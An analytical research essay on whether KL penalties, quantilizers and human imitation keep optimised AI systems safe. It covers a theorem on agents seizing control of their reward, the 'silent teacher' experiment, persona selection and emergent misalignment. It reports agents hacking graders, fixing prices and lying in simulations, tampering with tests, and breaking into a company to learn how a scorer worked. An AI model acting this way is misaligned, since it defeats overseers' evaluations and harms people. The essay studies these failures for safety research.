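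The policy's KL divergence from the imitator stays bounded because the imitator's predictions adapt to the switch. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that traders will buy the same share every time after the Sunday opening. If the policy buys that share 10,000 times in a row, the imitator assigns the whole run a probability of at least one in a million, so the total divergence is at most 13.8 nats. If the imitator instead gave each purchase an independent probability of one half, the total would be about 6,900 nats. A policy can also behave exactly like the imitator until E happens, which adds no divergence, and then use its whole KL budget on the switch.

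The theorem shows only that a policy can score high on U with little KL divergence from the base model. This becomes a safety problem if high scores are harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its total reward and could secure the maximum permanently only by taking control of the reward from its operators. Under those assumptions, only a fairly tight limit on lifetime KL divergence would prevent the takeover, even if the people being imitated would never attempt one.

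The proof limits the density ratio as well as the KL divergence, so it also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility possible under its ceiling on that ratio. So if it draws a complete policy from the imitator, with q at or below 2^−Δ, it scores at least as well on U as the policy in the theorem.

However, a quantilizer with a moderate q is far from this danger. At q = 0.01, the ceiling of 100 corresponds to 6.6 bits, less than one character of program text. Even a KL budget of 20 nats is only 29 bits. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small, since it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. In an ordinary programming language, this would still take thousands of bits, and a thousand bits is 693 nats. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a short conversation with a tight limit. It matters more for a long-running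 agent, since a budget of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens.

It is unclear what these numbers would be for a neural network. Program length depends on the programming language, and a network trained on human text might in effect have a very short code for "pursue this goal by any means", because so many stories and manuals describe goal-seeking.

### Why more data helps slowly

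The theorem's bound does not depend explicitly on the amount of training data. More data matters only because more simple events have already happened, so new events tend to be harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to an adult last month with the simplest new thing that happened in that person's second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

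The proof relies on the fact that reaching time step T is always a new event, and some very large values of T have short descriptions. After a trillion steps, for example, the ten-trillionth is still to come, and it can be written as "10^13". But the agent would have to wait nine times as long as it has already existed to reach that step. The result is weaker in practice than it sounds, because it does not guarantee that a simple new event will happen soon. Cohen and colleagues also point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This is better evidence that new situations are common, but it does not show that they are simple to describe.

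Replacing a KL limit with a limit on total variation distance can make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a 1% limit, a policy can move 1% of its probability to the action that scores highest on U, even if the reference policy never takes that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for U. A KL limit and a quantilizer both rule out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy, but a careful imitator gives zero probability to very few actions.

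### The silent teacher

To test the idea on a real model, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. The model being trained wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored each reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token episode. A designer would not want a teacher to maximise this score, even though happy students are plausibly a sign of good teaching.

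The Mixtral base model was also the reference for the KL divergence. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because either the rewards overwhelmed it once the policy found a good strategy, or the policy never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network that enforces a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They trained three policies with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it had earned much less reward than the others.

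The policies learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty replies leave room for many more within 256 tokens. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could keep both sides silent, and it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the spacing change, and the teacher only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent. In both cases, the teacher used most of the budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model predicted more of them.

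GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first policy in each pair won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

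Doubling the episode length to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget halved the average KL divergence per token. Empty turns remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low average per token therefore doesn't show that behaviour has stayed normal. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total KL divergence.

### From the base model to people

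Cohen and colleagues then argue that the silent policy is further from people than from the base model. If a policy always falls silent and stays within 10 nats of the base model, the base model must give that behaviour a probability of at least e^−10, or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who remarks, "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the policy is probably more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data.

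This calculation works only if the policy nearly always falls silent, and the 10-nat policy only partly succeeded at this. If it went silent in half of its conversations, the base model's probability of silence could be as low as one in two billion, and the conclusion would follow only if people went silent even less often than that. The 20-nat policy fell silent more reliably, but its threshold is e^−20, or about one in 485 million. Nobody checked how often such transcripts occur in the training data.

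The base model may also be predicting human text accurately. The web contains blank dialogue worksheets and transcripts that lost their words in conversion, and a document with five empty turns is likely to contain a sixth. If so, the model's probability of silence is right for a web page but too high for a teacher. That error is just as harmful to a designer who wants a reference for human conduct, but more text of the same kind would not correct it.

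The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a simple, unwanted pattern and settle into it with only a small total KL divergence from the base model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward. The study also used only one scenario and a base model from 2023, and a stronger model might assign the silent pattern a higher or lower probability.

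The paper's abstract describes all cutting-edge language models as RL agents with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. That is too broad. In RLHF, the penalty is usually based on distance from a fine-tuned model, and recipes such as DAPO drop the penalty, which removes even the imperfect protection that the paper criticises.

### Is the imitator itself dangerous?

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter (2025), have since defended imitation without further optimisation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction, because no person has ever gained total control over humanity and a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a person. They also reject six opposing arguments, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behaviour.

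This is compatible with the earlier theorem. If an imitator gives a disastrous policy one chance in a billion, drawing a single policy from it is very safe, but an optimiser with a budget of 21 nats can select the disastrous policy every time. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 selects it with a probability of at most one in ten million.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter doubted that imitation generalises worse than reward, arguing that if an agent can learn from experience what will be rewarded in a new situation, an imitator can probably work out what normal behaviour would be there. Another commenter replied that reward generalises further because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. The reply supports the worry about new situations, but it also means a strict limit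 would rule out some beneficial discoveries.

Another comment compared the silent teacher to the small changes to an image that fool a classifier. The commenter suggested requiring a text to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. That might catch the silent teacher, whose behaviour looks odd in summary, but the commenter noted that odd summaries might not be improbable. A base model that assigns too much probability to silent conversations could also assign too much to summaries of them.

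### An imitator that uses the lowest plausible estimate

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over hypotheses with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives. The method comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the demonstrator chooses the action instead.

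Suppose three hypotheses about a trader have weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and α is 0.1. The third drops out because 5% is less than a tenth of the total.

| | Cautious plan | Bold plan | Reckless plan | Ask the trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis with weight 70% | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis with weight 25% | 60% | 38% | 2% | – |
| Imitator | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and give the reckless plan at least a 0.5% probability, which an optimiser could amplify. This imitator gives it zero probability, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can choose the plan without the trader.

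The guarantee requires the true description of the demonstrator to stay among the hypotheses the imitator keeps. If that description starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. As long as it stays, the imitator's probability for every action is no higher than the demonstrator's, so the overrating factor λ is at most one, as a quantilizer needs. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the demonstrator. Similarly, if no action is more than 1/q times as likely under the policy as under the imitator, none is more than 1/q times as likely as under the demonstrator.

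### The price of asking for help

The main cost is the demonstrator's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is at most

A·α^−3·(24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. The imitator may never stop asking entirely, but the requests become rarer. Since α has to be well below w for the guarantee to be reliable, the limit grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. They call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved.

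In the paper's toy example, a travel agent decides which of four features a restaurant should have for each of three clients. The agent recommends each feature to each client with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 hypotheses about how the agent behaves. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. With α at 10^−14 and equal starting weights, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to be useful. In practice, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, which is roughly 4% of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

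Language would be much harder, because plausible hypotheses can agree on what a person would advise and still differ on the wording. If they agree on 99% of the probability at each token, only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-token reply would finish without the imitator asking for help. Comparing plans instead of wording would reduce these requests, but it would require a reliable way to sort texts by plan.

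The starting assumptions are also demanding. The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* explains that the true demonstrator must have a positive starting weight, and notes that the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator it models. But Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a real person will always differ somewhat from any computational model, and they have no general method for estimating w, which the designer needs to set α. They suggest that a good enough approximation might preserve the protection, but do not prove it.

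This limit also reduces capability, as any limit relative to people does. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not to the highest performance.

### Attempts at a practical version

Nobody seems to have built this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several trained networks might stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. Five networks trained on the same web text might all overrate the silent teacher, in which case even the lowest of their estimates would be too high.

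*POETS* (2026) trains a group of language-model policies that share most of one network, using about as much memory and computation as standard GRPO. But the group represents uncertainty about the reward, and the method picks one member at random instead of using the lowest probability that any member gives an action. All members also share one reference policy, so disagreement among them cannot reveal where that policy gives a harmful act too much probability.

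*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the closest practical relative, an algorithm for a group of k models of which at least s are safe. The algorithm draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that reply, divided by the average over all k. After R rejections, it returns nothing. The chance of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models, and the algorithm does not need to know which models those are.

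For example, suppose two of three models write a harmful program once in a million attempts, and the third does so half the time. Picking a model at random produces a harmful program about one time in six. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 does so at most once in 100,000 attempts. With s = 1, consensus sampling gives each reply at most R times the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so R corresponds to 1/q in the quantilizer bound, with that lowest probability as the reference.

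The method depends on the models giving similar probabilities to the same replies. Kalai and colleagues write that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and they call this a crucial limitation. If each round has a 0.1% chance of accepting a reply, 100 rounds end without one about 90% of the time. Their experiments used artificial distributions and image generation, so they do not show how often the method would answer when models write long texts. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so harm can build up over repeated use.

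Kalai and colleagues prove that their limit holds even when some members of the group are hostile. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can still sharply weaken the method's security, and proposes tracking rejections to identify and exclude those models. Neither approach helps when all the models share an error. If every base model gives the market-crashing plan one chance in 10,000 while people choose it once in a million, the models will agree on a probability that is 100 times too high.

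## Do post-trained models still write, reason and act like people?

A model's behaviour is human-typical if people do the same thing about as often, or more often. A model can be human-typical in one respect, such as its wording, reasoning, choice of actions or apparent character, but not in another. Models trained to follow instructions use some words more than a hundred times as often as people do. Reasoning RL doesn't reward human-like reasoning, and some agents have attacked the systems that score them. Researchers disagree about whether a human-like character underlies this behaviour. The quantilizer guarantee depends only on how often a model takes harmful actions compared with people.

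### Wording

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (*Do LLMs write like humans?*, 2024) collected 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic articles to television scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text, had each model write 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The two Llama 3 base models stayed close to human rates, while their instruction-tuned versions moved away from them. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

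The differences in vocabulary were larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as humans did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. If human and GPT-4o texts that contain "tapestry" use it equally often, about 0.15% of the human texts contain it. A 0.01-quantilizer over human writing could raise that share at most 100-fold, to 15%, so GPT-4o's use of this harmless word exceeds the quantilizer's limit.

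The base models' text was closer to human text but still distinguishable from it. Given equal numbers of human and Llama base texts, a simple classifier that added up the grammatical features picked the right source about 75% of the time. Some combination of features must therefore be about 50 percentage points more common in one source than in the other.

Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a Llama 3.1 base model matched human style best overall. Results depended on temperature, a sampling setting whose lower values favour likely tokens more strongly. When continuing a text, GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at 0. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on five kinds of writing. All seven wrote differently from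 people, and which came closest depended on the kind of writing rather than model size.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer instruction-tuned models use less varied grammar and vocabulary than human news writing or older base models. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models repeat themselves more than people do. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in its large collection of model texts and 870 times in the human one.

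More recent models show the same pattern. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews written by six models formed separate clusters on a map of writing style, with those by GPT-5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast among the furthest from the human reviews. The mapping method, t-SNE, doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters, so the separation is better evidence than the ranking of models by distance from the human reviews.

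### Predictability and the limits of fine-tuning

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, measured how predictable stories are. Working through published stories sentence by sentence, each of 28 models wrote its own next sentence. Sui then computed the average surprisal of that sentence and of the author's real one under the same model. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. If a model matched the authors' distribution, both sentences would have the same average surprisal, and the ratio between them would be about 1. These are the median ratios for stories from *The New Yorker*:

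| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

Post-training widened the gap in most families, but not in Llama or Mistral. The widening was smaller in larger models. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction tuning raised the ratio by 38% at 7 billion parameters and by 8% at 32 billion. But every base model had a ratio above 2, so part of the gap between the models and these authors existed before post-training.

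A high ratio means people often write things the model rarely would. The quantilizer guarantee allows this, since a quantilizer may drop options. Overused words are the opposite case, since the model writes them often and people rarely do.

Sui partly blames KL penalties, arguing that they pull models towards safe, typical text. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the mathematics counts against it. Korbak and colleagues showed that the best policy is even narrower without a penalty than with one.

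Supervised fine-tuning on human text has no reward to exploit, so it might seem to avoid these problems. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web documents and compared their output with human documents the models had not seen. Two simple checks were whether three sentences in a row began with the same word and whether non-English characters appeared.

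| Source | Three sentences with the same first word | Non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Model, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| Model, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| Model, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| Model, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |

At a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's own distribution, repetition is close to the human level, but stray characters are about 365 times as common as in human documents. Next-token training penalises these errors only lightly. If each text had 1,000 tokens, a stray character at one token in 2,200 would be enough for 36.5% of texts to contain one. Lowering the temperature removes most of the stray characters but makes the text repetitive, and none of the four settings matches people on both repetition and stray characters.

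Rosmine published these results without peer review and sells a competing training method. The fine-tuning started from instruction-tuned models because the base versions followed the prompts poorly. Earlier post-training may therefore account for some of the mismatch. The results still show that fine-tuning a model on human documents doesn't guarantee that its output will match the distribution of human text.

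### Reasoning

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model's reasoning can stop looking human. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. Its reasoning mixed languages and was often hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on readable examples and then added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered accuracy. Readable reasoning in a finished product may therefore reflect a separate decision by the developer.

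Even when a model's written reasoning is readable, it may not explain the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure either that the reasoning affects the answer or that a reader can use it to check the answer.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a small case of such a mismatch. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer by calling it incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. People seldom contradict a fact they have just checked.

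Odd reasoning does no harm in itself, since a plan worked out in a mixture of English and Chinese may be the same plan a careful person would choose. But the guarantee is most useful when it applies to plans, which requires someone to sort a model's outputs by plan. If the reasoning is unreadable or has little effect on the answer, they can only sort by the model's actions. For example, a coding assistant might sensibly explain an honest solution and then submit a program that tampers with the tests. Its reasoning would look typical of a person even if almost no programmer would submit that program.

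### Choice of action

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three language models changed the wording of essays much more than people did when revising. When people revised, the frequency of each word class typically changed by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56%.

Exploiting a scorer can be more harmful. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* quoted the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which cites an OpenAI training run where models hacked the grading system to get higher scores. The researchers caught them partly because the models' reasoning included the phrase "let's hack". Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and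 lied in negotiations. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

These cases show that such behaviour occurs, but we can't calculate a density ratio without knowing how often agents and people do this when they have the chance. People also fix prices and cheat in tests. If one manager in ten would fix prices in the same simulation, an agent that always does so exceeds the human rate by a factor of only 10. That is within the factor of 100 that a 0.01-quantilizer allows, and the problem would be using human managers as the reference.

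A small experiment could show that a low ceiling fails. Suppose an agent tampers with a scorer in 30% of its runs, and none of 1,000 people with the same task and access do. At 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of people would tamper, so the agent does it at least 100 times as often. Showing that a ceiling holds takes far more data. If people tamper once in a million attempts, a ceiling of 100 allows the agent to tamper once in 10,000 runs. To show that the agent stays below that rate, researchers would need about 30,000 runs without tampering, as well as millions of observations of people.

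The comparison has to give people and agents the same instructions, tools and incentives, but it can't equalise their skill. Some people would leave the scorer alone only because they couldn't find a way to change it, while an agent might find one in seconds. The guarantee depends on what people do, whatever their reasons, so their inability makes the reference safer. But it also means that a harmful plan requiring superhuman skill has almost no probability under γ, so an agent that carries out such a plan even once in a million runs could exceed any useful ceiling.

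### A character selected from human text

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, known as the persona selection model, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier form of this idea, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF acts roughly like conditioning the pretrained model on some evidence. Korbak and colleagues had already shown that the optimum under a KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian update. The hypothesis adds the empirical claim that real training behaves like such an update. In the persona version, the evidence is about what sort of character is speaking.

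Even if this were exactly true, post-training could raise a character's probability from 0.001 under the base model to 1, which would be a KL divergence of 6.9 nats.

Several kinds of evidence support the persona view. Models sometimes describe themselves as human without any apparent reward for it. When a user asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short introduction to the idea, even claims that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like.

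Evidence from inside the networks is harder to dismiss as metaphor. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and others (2025), who found a direction in the network's activity that tracks how Assistant-like a character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their view.

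However, a character drawn from human text may not be human. Some of the network features active when Claude talks to users are related to chatbots and video-game characters. When given an opening that mentioned a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished model behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Villains can be far more common in novels than in real life, so a character's frequency in text is a poor estimate of how often people act that way.

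One LessWrong commenter thought that "human-like" overstated the resemblance. Unlike any programmer, a model can write a whole file of code token by token without getting tired or bored, and a coding assistant starts each session without remembering the last. The commenter expected our models to have more in common with models trained on an alien civilisation's text than with people. Another replied that only a model trained on human text could predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma. The two claims are compatible, since the first is mostly about how models do their work and the second is about which choices they can predict.

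### Narrow training and broad changes in character

Emergent misalignment is the main test case for the persona view. Betley and others reported in 2025 that a model trained to answer simple requests with insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples concerned only code. Marks and colleagues argue that if a malicious author is more likely than an honest one to write such code, training on it makes the model more likely to act as a malicious character in every context.

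A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a base model allows for careful, careless and malicious authors, and the training data consist of five programs, each with a security flaw. In case A, a careful author would add a flaw to 1% of programs, a careless one to 20% and a malicious one to 90%. Case B is the same, except that the careless author also adds a flaw to 90%.

| Author | Share before training | Share after, case A | Share after, case B |
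|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 1% | 95% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 99% | 5% |

The LessWrong discussion was about which case is closer to the truth. One commenter argued that incompetent programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so insecure code should suggest incompetence. The commenter added that if the model had stayed harmless, supporters of the persona view could have claimed that result as a success too. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples look deliberate, because each completion is only a few lines long and always contains a vulnerability. The author estimated that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file.

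The author also pointed out that openly malicious behaviour remains rare in these models, and that the persona view predicts only an increase over the original model. In Case B, the malicious share stays small but is 50 times what it was. Base rates therefore affect the size of the change but don't remove it. The commenter's complaint about hindsight is still fair, and predictions made in advance would be stronger support for the persona view.

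Other results are harder to explain in either direction. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. The sceptical commenter conceded that it was a stretch to explain this by a modern subculture that likes old bird names. In inoculation prompting experiments, researchers kept the insecure code nearly the same but changed the user's message to ask for it explicitly. With this change, the code was consistent with an obliging author, and the model no longer became broadly misaligned.

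Wang and others (2025) found an internal feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Adjusting it increased or suppressed the misaligned behaviour. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, which is good evidence that the training strengthened something already present. A developer who checked only coding tasks would therefore underestimate how far the harmful behaviour had spread.

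### Goals that imitation did not supply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning (RL). Imitation makes an action likely because people take it, whereas RL on outcomes reinforces whatever scored well, even if no person has ever done it. Byrnes accepts that Claude's generally pleasant behaviour is some evidence about current language models. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he attributes most of the danger to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he expects to differ systematically from today's models even if it develops from research on them.

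Marks and colleagues accept that RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character behind it. Networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. With language models, Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse the characters from pretraining, because that is a simple way to fit data made up mostly of helpful conversations. How much new ability RL adds to a language model is unsettled. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

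They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which developers train a model to keep users engaged and it learns to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. The system would pursue the goal of holding the user's attention even if none of the characters had that goal. Each reply could pass for a person's, but the conversation as a whole would follow a strategy that none of the simulated people had. The six-move scheme to crash a market has the same structure.

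One experiment suggests that post-training can affect text outside the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads would lead to a task the model tends to prefer and tails to one it tends to avoid. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. A model that only predicted what users write should not favour either side of the coin. Marks and colleagues do not think such results settle whether the model has goals apart from those of its characters.

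More RL might also change the Assistant instead of replacing it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, training on long tasks gradually distorts an honest character, for example by narrowing what counts as a lie, until useful subgoals such as gathering resources become goals in their own right. Discussing this scenario, one of the persona post's authors compared the result to mammals' forelimbs, which share an ancestral structure but have become very different from it. The final character would descend from human-like ones but resemble none of them. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the persona view fails for superintelligence even if it is roughly true today. Pretraining data contain no examples of a real superintelligent AI, so a model trained to become one would have to extrapolate.

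Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence for the persona view than against Byrnes. A theory in which training strengthens only the rewarded action doesn't explain why training on insecure code would lead a model to threaten humanity, or why changing the prompt would prevent this. But those experiments trained models to imitate written examples, while Byrnes is concerned with RL on outcomes. Marks and colleagues expect scaling up post-training to create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character. They had not noticed the persona view becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression.

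Either account could explain why a model exploits its scorer. The Assistant might have become a character who cheats, or RL might have built a tendency to raise scores that has little to do with character. One of the persona post's authors acknowledged that behaviours such as power-seeking and gaming evaluations could arise either way, and that the two origins are hard to tell apart.

### The comparison that the guarantee needs

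In the quantilizer proof, a harmless action adds nothing to the expected harm, however much more often the model takes it than people do. So the proof needs the ceiling to hold only for harmful actions.

GPT-4o's frequent use of "tapestry" is therefore irrelevant to the guarantee unless it causes harm. An assistant that reasoned in three languages at once would be easy to tell from a person, but it could still satisfy the guarantee if it caused market crashes no more often than people do.

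The reverse case, in which a model seems human but causes disasters far more often, is more dangerous. Suppose one in a million human replies proposes a plan that crashes the market. An assistant's advice follows the human distribution, except that one reply in 1,000 is such a plan. Crashes are then about 1,000 times as common as under human advice. But given equal numbers of human and model replies, even the best possible detector would identify the source of a single reply only about 50.05% of the time. Tests of style could hardly distinguish this assistant from a safe one.

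A human-like character is not sufficient either, because some people are reckless and some fictional characters are worse. Character is useful mainly for predicting behaviour in untested situations. If a model's harmful actions come from a stable character, how often they occur in one kind of task is some guide to how often they occur in others. But if they come from a learned tendency to raise scores, a million harmless conversations are a poor guide to what an agent will do when it can access the program that scores it.

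## Can the post-trained model serve as its own reference distribution?

The quantilizer proof works for any γ, so a developer can name the post-trained model as the reference. If a system draws 100 replies from that model and returns the best one, its expected hidden cost is at most 100 times the model's own, however far training has moved the model from its base. But the developer then loses the reason to believe that γ has a low cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a suitable reference as one from which a developer can draw many times without ever getting a bad output. People have a long record that gives some idea of how often they cause disasters. A new model has only its test results and its use so far, which fall well short of showing the very low disaster rates that a quantilizer needs.

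### What a clean test record establishes

If a disaster has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a disaster, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A 0.01-quantilizer multiplies that limit by 100. The last column below assumes a service that makes a million decisions a day.

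| Trials without a disaster | Limit for the model | Limit for a 0.01-quantilizer | Disasters per day within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 in 10 million | 0.3 |

The true rate could be zero in every row, but the tests can't rule out the listed rate. To show that this service would cause at most one expected disaster a year, the developer would need about 110 billion clean trials. A million decisions a day is also a modest assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day.

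The developer could instead test the quantilizer itself. A million harmless decisions would limit its rate of harm to three in a million, but they would take 100 million draws from the model, because each decision uses 100. If the developer checked those draws one by one and found no harm, the result would limit the model's rate to three in 100 million and the quantilizer's to the same three in a million. Testing the quantilizer directly requires checking only a hundredth as many outputs, but the result covers only the utility function used in the test, while a limit on the model's own rate covers any utility function chosen later.

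### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

Small tests can make a model look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They recorded each model's most predictable answer, then drew 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
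| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. At this scale, even a judge that wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one safe answer for 63% of requests. Still, the models differ so much that judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

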